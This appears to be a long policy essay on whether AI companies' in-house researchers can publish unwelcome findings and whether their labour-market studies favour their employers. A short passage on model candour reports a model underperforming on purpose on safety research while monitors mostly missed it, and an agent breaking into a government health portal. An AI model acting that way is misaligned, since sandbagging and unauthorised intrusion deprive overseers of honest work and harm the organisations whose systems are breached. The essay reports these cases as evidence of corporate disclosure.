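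Some of the conflict is avoidable, though. An economist needs to attend the developers' meetings, see the test results and hear about a training run before it starts, but none of this requires the head of a product to set the economist's pay or decide which papers come out. A company could let its researchers share daily work with the developers and still keep the other three kinds of separation, which cover managers, budget and publication rights.

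Twitter's META team came fairly close to having both influence and independence. It worked with product teams, helped to change a product and published embarrassing findings, but it had no protection from a new owner who wanted to cut costs. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which picks most of its own projects and has worked with safety staff, has also had some of each. So one unit can have both influence and a good deal of independence, as long as the company's leaders want it to. No AI company is known to have given a unit both in a way that its leaders could not reverse.

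Even with strong protections, researchers who advise on a model would still be judging their own advice. A company could reduce this problem by having some social scientists help design a model and different ones study the results. The second group would need access to the training records without relying on the developers' goodwill. Anthropic could try this within its Institute, but both groups would still answer to Jack Clark.

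## Are unwelcome findings held back?

Defenders and critics of these units disagree first about whether companies hold back findings that would hurt them. Evidence about OpenAI, Google and Meta comes from former employees, leaked documents and court cases, and its quality varies widely. The best evidence is a document that outsiders can read in full. Named witnesses may misremember or bear a grudge, but other people can question them and check their stories. An anonymous source may be just as truthful, and may be risking a career, but readers have to rely on the journalist's judgment.

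When a manager blocks a finished paper, a draft still exists, but there is almost no evidence when a manager makes it so tiresome to get approval for work on a subject that researchers give up on it.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on economic harm from AI, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the large study of how people use ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which retells WIRED's story, he left that September, frustrated with limits on publishing. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

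Cunningham was in a good position to judge. He had already worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, according to his staff page at METR, the nonprofit where he now studies what AI models can do. But he wrote the message for colleagues, and the public knows its contents only through WIRED's sources. The reason for the second departure is even less clear.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff on Slack that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world has to "take agency for the outcomes". WIRED saw the message, which makes it the best-documented part of the story. Kwon could have meant that OpenAI should publish a forecast of job losses together with a plan to help the people affected, which would be more useful than the forecast alone. He could also have meant that OpenAI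 should hold back the forecast until it had a plan, which could take years because nobody has a good plan for mass unemployment.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. The expansion does not rebut the allegation, because a company can do more research and still publish selectively.

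But the allegation is also vague. WIRED's anonymous sources said that OpenAI preferred to promote good news, such as its estimate that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, whom it describes as an expert in damage control. Neither point identifies a study that OpenAI stopped. The estimate of time saved shows only that OpenAI publishes good news.

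Miles Brundage's complaint is better evidence because he published it under his own name, but it is milder than many retellings. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), he wrote that people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable at a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he had not always agreed with its position, and the constraints had become "too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

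Meyer says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on a draft of the post. His comments may have softened it, or they may just mean that he and Brundage parted on good terms. Brundage described a review process that wore him down, but he did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a result. Such a process could keep a good deal of research from the public without anyone rejecting a paper.

Meyer recalls that Altman had already rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Press reports at the time said he feared the paper would hurt OpenAI while US regulators were investigating the company. Any company might worry about that, but an economist who hears that a director was rebuked over a paper will probably be careful about what they publish.

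OpenAI's review process probably discouraged some work, since two senior researchers independently found it too restrictive. Nobody has shown publicly that it suppressed a particular finding about jobs.

### Google's edits

At Google, journalists have been able to compare a draft with the published paper.

The better-known dispute is over a 2020 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, wrote it with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They argued that training such models takes a great deal of energy, that the models absorb prejudice from text on the web, and that their fluent output fools people into thinking they understand what they write. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would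 not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that it fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said on the company's behalf that the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are ordinary complaints about a paper, but another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard. Missing references are also easy to add, so they are an odd reason to withdraw a paper.

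"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 and became one of the most famous papers in its field. Google could not have stopped it entirely, because the argument used public sources and Emily Bender, a co-author, did not work there. If the paper had relied on Google's private data, the company could have blocked it.

In December 2020 Reuters reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that Google had added a further layer of review for research on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up these topics, which included face analysis and sorting people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google's reviewers had asked authors not to cast the company's technology in a negative light.

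One of those papers was about recommendation systems like the one that chooses videos on YouTube. The draft that Reuters saw raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and increase political polarisation. In the published version, the authors wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness. A manager had told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. That month, Dean said Google was improving its review of papers because too many checks could become cumbersome.

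The draft, the final text and the manager's instruction are strong evidence that Google's review changed what readers learned from that paper, and evidence on this subject is rarely better. But the episode is six years old and involved only three papers, out of the hundreds that Google's researchers publish each year. It would be unfair to assume that Google DeepMind's economists now work under the same rules.

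### Meta's internal research

Meta's internal research is better documented than any AI company's, thanks first to Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied thousands of pages before leaving the company, then called Facebook. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on them in September 2021. In a 2019 presentation, Facebook's researchers had told colleagues that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook had not published this finding. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that, according to the research he had seen, social apps could benefit mental health.

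Facebook replied that the Journal had misrepresented the work. It said the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues, and that on the 11 other measures of well-being, such as loneliness, struggling girls said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. This was a fair objection, and asking teenagers what makes them unhappy is a poor way to establish causes. But Facebook could have published the survey in 2019 with those caveats. Outsiders were able to assess them only because an employee had leaked the slides.

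A later study had a stronger design. In Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The study became public in November 2025 through a filing by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta. The lawyers alleged that Meta had cancelled further work and blamed the result on negative press coverage, although some of its staff thought the result was valid. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped because the method was flawed.

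The method did have a weakness, because people who give up Facebook know that they have done so and may feel better because they expect to. That is a reason to run a better experiment, or to publish the first one and explain the problem, rather than to drop the question.

In 2025, employees accused Meta of hiding research on children in virtual reality. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a US Senate subcommittee that September. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, through Meta's headset. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

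Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said that privacy rules required it to delete data from children under 13 whose parents had not consented, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues connected with its virtual-reality division. The privacy argument could justify deleting the recording, but it is harder to see why it would prevent Meta from keeping an anonymous note that a child had met a predator. The count of approved studies does not show how many Meta finished or published.

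### The legal cost of knowing

A company sued in the United States usually has to give the other side's lawyers any relevant internal documents, including research and the emails about it. A company is at fault for failing to warn of a danger only if it knew or should have known about the danger. Research that contradicts a company's statements makes it easier to prove that the company deceived the public. If the company knowingly disregarded a risk, a jury may also add punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim.

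Two juries found against Meta in the same week of March 2026. According to MLex, a legal news service, state prosecutors in New Mexico argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with internal findings, many of which it had kept secret. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law. It counted 37,500 violations of each of two provisions, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation.

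A juror said the number reflected the jury's estimate of how many New Mexico teenagers Meta might have affected, according to Quartz. The state had wanted about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal (Fortune, 2026).

A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Her family accused the companies of making their products addictive despite internal research showing that the products could damage teenagers' mental health, according to California Courts' *California jury finds Meta, Google liable for teen’s mental distress* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports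 additional punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million.

Meta can afford this. It took in more than $375 million on an average day in 2024. But the Los Angeles case was one of many, and if a thousand other plaintiffs each won $4.2 million from Meta, it would owe them $4.2 billion.

The cost of fixing the product partly determines whether such verdicts deter research or only concealment. Suppose a company suspects that a feature of its chatbot harms people. If the feature is harmful, users will sue and win $100 million in compensation, plus $100 million in punitive damages if the company's files show that it knew.

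| What the company does | Cost if the fix is cheap | Cost if the fix is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Never studies the feature | $100 million | $100 million |
| Studies it and hides the harm | $200 million | $200 million |
| Studies it and fixes the harm | $50 million | $500 million |

The company does best to investigate and act if the fix costs $50 million, but not to investigate at all if it costs $500 million because the feature is central to the product. In this example, the law discourages research into the harms that the company would be least willing to fix. Courts can reduce the problem by punishing deliberate ignorance as severely as concealment. A public warning might also reduce the damages, though the company would lose some customers.

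There is some evidence that Meta's lawyers reasoned this way. The 2025 whistleblowers said lawyers had advised against collecting sensitive data about children. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not keep certain legal advice confidential, because its lawyers appeared to have told researchers to block or remove findings to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that it had not deleted or destroyed any findings.

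The New Mexico verdict could encourage other companies to publish unwelcome findings. The state built its case on the gap between what Meta knew and what it told the public, which Meta could have closed by publishing. But it could also have closed the gap by doing less research or making fewer promises about safety, and a cautious lawyer might recommend both.

AI companies have not visibly retreated from the subject. Anthropic opened its Institute two weeks before the verdicts, and OpenAI added its Strategic Futures team four months after them. In October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI released the figure in an announcement that a new model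 handled such conversations better. Presenting a problem together with a remedy may be what Kwon had in mind for hard subjects. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have published the figure without an improvement to report.

### Candour about models

Companies' own reports of their models' misbehaviour are the best evidence against a general habit of concealment. By 16 October 2026, according to a Fortune report that month, OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as making models more capable. OpenAI added that its monitors had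 mostly missed this and that it had not found the exact cause.

This is damaging for a company to publish about a product it wants customers to trust with their work, and few outsiders could have found it. Publishing it is much stronger evidence of candour than a general promise to be open. OpenAI was slower to disclose other cases. Most of the 19 incidents dated from May or June. One of its agents broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

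But companies have reasons to publish a model's faults that apply less to its economic effects. A company can often correct a fault in its next model, so the embarrassment is temporary. Victims of a break-in may notice it themselves, so silence is risky. California's SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not job losses.

Outsiders also check some of the companies' safety claims. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned Anthropic's method for assessing the risks from its models but agreed that the risk was low. A company that expects such a review has less to gain by leaving out bad news. Outsiders with similar access rarely review the work of the companies' economists.

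### Candour about jobs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large part of white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. A warning about an industry also does a company less harm than an unwelcome finding about its own product or staff.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the company was filling a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior people as its use of AI agents grew. By August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers combined employment records with surveys, internal messages and 17 long interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report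 on the study.

Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. The number of junior hires may not have fallen, however. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) points out that the company tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before. If Anthropic hired 100 technical staff in the first period and 300 in the second, for example, it would have hired 27 junior staff each time.

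The shares alone do not show that Anthropic hired fewer beginners, but the survey of managers is more direct evidence that AI reduced hiring. About a third of managers of machine-learning staff, and a fifth of managers of software engineers, said that using AI had led them to hire fewer people. The researchers also acknowledged that measures within one company could not solve the wider loss of entry-level work.

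Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, and that Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The timing gave them some reason, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Wilmers and colleagues also reported that the company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. The study might therefore be very attractive to a finance director deciding whether to buy Claude, even though it would alarm a graduate looking for a first job.

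The study is valuable, but it is therefore a weak test of whether Anthropic publishes findings against its own interest. A better test is a result that both workers and customers would dislike. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published one in January 2026, from an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster. Employers who hoped AI would train junior staff more quickly would learn from this that it might slow their training instead.

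Anthropic has published at least one economic finding that was bad for business. A study of how many people its customers had laid off after buying Claude would be harder to publish, because it might upset the customers who bring in the most money. Anthropic and OpenAI could both attempt such a study, since they know who their business customers are and how much they use the models, and could ask them for employment records or match them with public records.

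### Anthropic's report on itself

Anthropic's first annual report on its public purpose, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), also shows how differently the company treats safety and economics. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and that it owes the public an honest accounting. Anthropic itself chose the goals by which the report measures progress.

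Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page defines the first goal partly by harm, saying that people should be able to develop and use powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The two economic goals are about gains, namely that AI brings unprecedented growth and prosperity and that its benefits reach everyone. Evidence of job losses would be relevant to both economic goals, but neither commits Anthropic to counting lost jobs. When it announced its public benefit fund, Anthropic acknowledged that AI could cause instability for many workers and said it had committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem.

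The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust provide two pages of commentary at the end of the report. They are more independent than the managers whose work they discuss, and it would embarrass Anthropic if they contradicted the company in its own report. But their commentary on a finished report can reveal missing research only if they know what the researchers began, and publishing their remarks does not give them that knowledge.

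Outside critics have examined Anthropic's legal promises more closely than its accounting. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the company's share-sale filing leaves it leeway on its commitment to humanity, just as investors' demands for profit are about to test that commitment. The second prospectus that Chakravorti has called for, covering risks to the public, would put more of the relevant facts in one place, but it would still depend on the company to disclose its findings.

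### Counting the studies that disappear

More leaks would reveal individual cases but could not show how common they are. Outsiders would also need to know how many studies a company began and how many it published, which they could learn from a public register. Researchers would enter their question, their data, what they planned to measure and the date before looking at any results, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Later they would record whether the company had published, delayed or stopped the study, and why.

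Suppose a company finished 50 registered studies, 25 with reassuring results and 25 with worrying ones. If it published 20 of the reassuring studies and 10 of the worrying ones, its publication rates would be 80% and 40%. A gap that large would be hard to explain by chance or by some results being too dull to publish. Someone outside the company would have to read the unpublished studies, in confidence if necessary, and classify each as reassuring or worrying. Otherwise managers could call a worrying result inconclusive and leave it out of the comparison.

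An employee with a tool like Clio can try out a question on usage data in an afternoon and register a study only if the answer is welcome. This is harder to do with a clinical trial, which takes deliberate planning. To address this selective registration, the software could log every question automatically. Most entries would be trivial, and some would reveal product plans, so an outside auditor might have to see the full log while the public saw only the resulting studies.

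Company lawyers would dislike this, because a register is a dated list of the dangers a company suspected, which would be very useful to plaintiffs. If it led companies to begin fewer studies, the public might know less. In return, lawmakers could offer some protection, for example by barring punitive damages for a harm that a company had registered, investigated and published promptly. Victims would still receive compensation, and a company that hid its results would lose the protection.

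Smaller steps would help in the meantime. OpenAI could give former economists written permission to describe any paper it stopped or changed, with confidential data removed. If there were no such papers, giving this permission would be the quickest way to show it. Anthropic's trustees could ask how many impact studies the company began, published and abandoned during the year, and print the three numbers in their commentary. The newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, might be well suited to raise the question, since, according to Kahn, he has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI.

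## Do the published findings favour the company that paid for them?

Economists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all discussed whether AI is raising US unemployment, and none has reported a clear effect so far. That suits their employers, which sell AI to businesses and do not want to be blamed for layoffs. But most economists outside the industry who ask the same question reach the same conclusion. The outside studies that do find harm mostly measure the hiring and pay of people at the start of their careers rather than unemployment.

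### OpenAI's map of jobs at risk

In April 2026 OpenAI published a study of 921 occupations, which together account for about 148 million US jobs. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, asked three questions about each occupation:

- Could AI do or speed up much of the work? The scores come from a 2023 paper that OpenAI researchers co-wrote.
- Does the job still need a person, because of the law, physical work or a relationship such as a teacher's with a pupil? OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model made this judgement.
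- If the work became cheaper, would customers buy much more of it? A GPT-5.4 model estimated this too.

The answers put each occupation into one of four groups. Richmond then compared the groups' use of ChatGPT in late 2025, and their unemployment rates in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households.

| Group | Share of jobs | Working time AI could affect | Working time matched by ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
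|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of automation | 18% | 90% | 24% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 67% | 15% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Could grow | 12% | 72% | 23% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

Unemployment rose most in the jobs that AI affects least, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were already putting many people out of work.

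The answer to the third question largely determines whether an occupation shrinks or grows. Suppose AI lets 100 graphic designers complete each piece of work with 10% less labour, and the price falls by 10%. The work will need about 104 designers if customers order 15% more, but about 95 if they order 5% more. A modest error in estimating the increase in orders can therefore make a shrinking occupation look like a growing one.

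ChatGPT use is almost as high in the jobs that could grow as in those at high risk, so usage data don't distinguish the two groups. The distinction depends on a language model's estimate of demand, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer a high one. Richmond admits that demand is the least directly observed part of the framework. In the one comparison that might expose a bias, the model's estimate was lower than the evidence suggested. It estimated that a 10% fall in price would raise demand for teachers' work by 3% to 4.5%, whereas a study of teachers in Wisconsin implied about 7%.

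The results are also less settled than the percentages suggest. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, gives software developers as an example of workers whose jobs will reorganise. But Richmond lists their work among the most responsive to lower prices, which under the framework's rules should put them in the group that could grow.

### Anthropic's calm data and alarming scenarios

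Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief economist, Peter McCrory, have given the public quite different impressions of AI's effect on jobs. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. According to a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2026), McCrory wrote in a July 2026 essay that 18 months of the company's research showed no significant effect on the US labour market.

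McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment had not risen faster in the first group, but that employers were hiring fewer young people for highly exposed jobs. He also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

Amodei and McCrory could both be right, because Amodei was describing the next few years and McCrory the last few. Still, McCrory has some freedom in what he says if he can publicly undercut the chief executive's best-known prediction.

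In September 2026 Anthropic published scenarios for 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the model behind them, which treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. The user chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people adopt it, how much time it saves and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment.

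In the modest scenario, AI adds 1.6% to GDP by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the substantial scenario, it adds 8.3%, and employment in office and professional work falls by about 4%. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher, but nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, and pay for this group is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI.

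In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, growth from AI adds almost nothing to workers' total income. GDP reaches $44.4 trillion and workers receive 45.2% of it, or about $20.1 trillion. Without AI, GDP would be about $33.5 trillion and workers would receive 60%, which is also about $20.1 trillion. Almost all of the $11 trillion gain goes to the owners of capital, who presumably include Anthropic's shareholders.

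Some of the model's simplifications make AI look less harmful. It assumes that a displaced office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, and that people who lose their jobs do not cause further layoffs by spending less. The model probably also understates AI's benefits, because it assumes that AI speeds up scientific discovery only slightly. Korinek and colleagues state all of these simplifications openly. Anthropic also had 18 outside economists comment on a draft, including Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI frustrated with its limits on publishing. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

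Scenarios without probabilities can't turn out to be wrong, which is a drawback in research. When McCrory spoke at Harvard that month, the economist Jason Furman asked him to come back one day and explain which of his forecasts had failed, according to The Harvard Crimson. That request could apply to McCrory's July forecast but not to the scenarios.

### Google's economists

Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that he had seen no evidence of a white-collar jobs apocalypse. *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI ‘Cascade Effect’ on Jobs* (2026) reports that he did worry that companies would copy one another's layoffs to look modern, even if the cuts left them worse off.

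His group's first large project is theoretical. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economy will change most when AI agents become good at working together, and not just at individual tasks. Legg is also Imas's manager. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment. If he is right, a steady unemployment rate would not mean that workers are unaffected.

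Other Google staff have also taken both sides on job losses. Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, told an audience at MIT that technology routinely creates more jobs than it destroys, according to MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs*. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* takes the large-scale displacement of workers seriously enough to assess 24 policies for dealing with it. The paper recommends a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level.

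### What outside economists find

The Budget Lab at Yale, a university research centre, has found little sign that AI is disrupting the labour market. In October 2026 it reported no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Its researchers described an earlier study for Brookings, a think tank. They had looked for workers moving out of the jobs most at risk, and found the labour market broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

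Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that many people expect AI to hurt first. They found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees.

Two other studies found clear damage to young people's job prospects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment held steady. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely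 to be employed at first and earned 13% less, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

These results can be reconciled because the unemployment rate counts only people who are working or looking for work. Suppose that out of 100 new graduates, 90 have jobs, five are looking for one and five are doing something else, such as further study. A year later, in a similar group of 100, 85 have jobs, five are looking and ten are doing something else. Five fewer graduates are employed, but the unemployment rate has risen only from 5.3% to 5.6%. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop also counts as employed.

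This can't be the whole explanation, because Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, and still found no significant increase. Sample size also matters. The household survey that Fairlie and Wu, OpenAI and Anthropic used covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it can easily miss a change among 22-year-olds in a few occupations.

The most recent evidence is an estimate, reported by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted, mainly because of slow hiring rather than layoffs. AI is only one possible cause.

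### How much of the difference is slant?

The companies' results on overall unemployment do not noticeably favour them, since Yale's researchers found much the same. Their results on young workers give more reason for suspicion. Richmond did not break the figures down by age, and assigned unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so OpenAI's table omits graduates who have never found a first job. OpenAI's summary acknowledges that AI might affect hiring and entry-level openings first. The payroll study had first appeared about eight months earlier, so the company could have given this group much more attention. Anthropic's McCrory used the same survey but did report the slowdown in young people's hiring.

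A sponsor's preferred explanation can be correct. Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, and Zanna Iscenko found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and argued that rising interest rates fitted the timing better than AI did. The finding is convenient for Google, but a review for Brookings notes that a separate team, Frank and colleagues, found similar results.

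Company influence can also enter outside research through the measurements it uses. Other economists routinely use the score that Richmond took from the 2023 paper, which estimates how much AI could affect each job. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) relied on Anthropic's published usage data for 321 occupations. They found slower wage growth where people used AI more, but no detectable effect on employment. That fits Imas's prediction, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse among young workers, whose employment fell more than their pay. If the scores or usage data are wrong about which jobs are exposed, independent studies that use them could be wrong too. Researchers can guard against this by repeating their work with several measures. The Brookings review describes one team that did so and reached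 broadly the same conclusions.

### Faster or slower with AI?

Two well-known experiments with programmers had opposite results. In 2023 Sida Peng and three colleagues, from Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT, reported that programmers with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished a task in 55.8% less time than those without it. In 2025 METR, the nonprofit where Cunningham now works, reported that AI tools made programmers take 19% longer.

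GitHub sells Copilot and METR has no coding tool to sell, but their experiments also differed in nearly every other way, so the gap between their results can't confidently be attributed to sponsorship.

| | GitHub and Microsoft trial | METR trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 freelance programmers | 16 experienced open-source developers |
| Work | One small web server, written from scratch | 246 real fixes and improvements to large projects |
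| Knowledge of the code | None needed | Five years on the project, on average |
| Main tool | An early Copilot, which suggested code during typing | Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |

A small web server is a standard exercise, and an AI model's training data will include many examples. METR's developers worked on software they knew very well, much of it with unwritten conventions the AI had no access to, and they had to check and correct its output. They also misjudged the effect, expecting before the trial that AI would save them 24% of their time and still believing afterwards that it had saved them 20%.

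If sponsorship influenced the GitHub trial, it probably did so through the choice of task. A short exercise that everyone starts from scratch is a sensible first experiment because the results are easy to compare, but it also makes the product look good. Researchers at Microsoft, which owns Copilot, later helped run trials with almost 4,900 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Expressed in the same way, the GitHub trial's 2023 result would be about 126% more. Microsoft therefore helped show that the benefit in ordinary work was much smaller than in the earlier trial.

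In Anthropic's experiment with an unfamiliar programming library, AI users were not significantly faster, which also counts against a simple link between sponsor and result.

METR's estimate changed as the tools improved. In February 2026 it reported that developers from its first trial now seemed to finish 18% sooner with AI, with a plausible range from 38% sooner to 9% later. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% sooner. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some developers who no longer wanted to work without AI didn't take part, or didn't submit the tasks on which it would have helped them most. Quoting the 19% slowdown as the effect of current AI is therefore as selective as quoting the 55.8% speedup to promote it.

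### What companies choose to study

A company can also make its product look better by studying some subjects more than others. In 2025 Ilan Strauss and three colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project, a research group that campaigns for more openness from AI companies, examined what the industry publishes on the safety and reliability of AI. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they found 1,178 on these subjects. The authors worked at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities.

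The companies' papers increasingly covered work done before a model's release, such as training it to behave as intended and testing it. The companies gave less attention than before to problems after release, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on AI in medicine and finance, on misinformation, on persuasive or addictive features, on false answers and on copyright.

This pattern is worrying because usage data would help researchers study many of these subjects, and several of them could lead to lawsuits. But there are innocent explanations. Much of the companies' research is done to build the next model, so it concentrates on training and testing, and the engineers who do it may have little interest in hospitals or banks.

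Counting papers has limits too, since one thorough study of addictive features might be worth more than 20 minor ones. The count also provides little evidence about economic research. It ended before the publication of OpenAI's estimate of how many users talk about suicide and Anthropic's study of conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality. Both concern what happens after release, and an updated count could show whether they were exceptions.

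### Does alarm or reassurance serve the company?

Critics accuse different AI companies of slanting the evidence in opposite directions. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, responded to an essay by Jack Clark by accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-up customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that it had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53.

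The exemption is a fairly good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't rule out other ways that AI companies could benefit from alarm. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in 2026 that people who confidently predict mass job losses might have an ulterior motive such as raising money, according to CXM's *The AI Job Displacement Narrative Is Shifting. Employee Anxiety Isn’t*. Investors may be attracted to a technology that can replace millions of office workers. Hassabis has an interest too, since Google wants to avoid a public backlash against AI.

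Anthropic uses its research in politics. It cites its own labour study in a policy document warning that AI may become a general substitute for human work. When the company published its scenarios, Clark said that policymakers "should get ready to spend", according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). He argued that very fast growth would give governments much more money to support displaced workers. That may be good advice, but it also suits an AI company better than a proposal to slow down.

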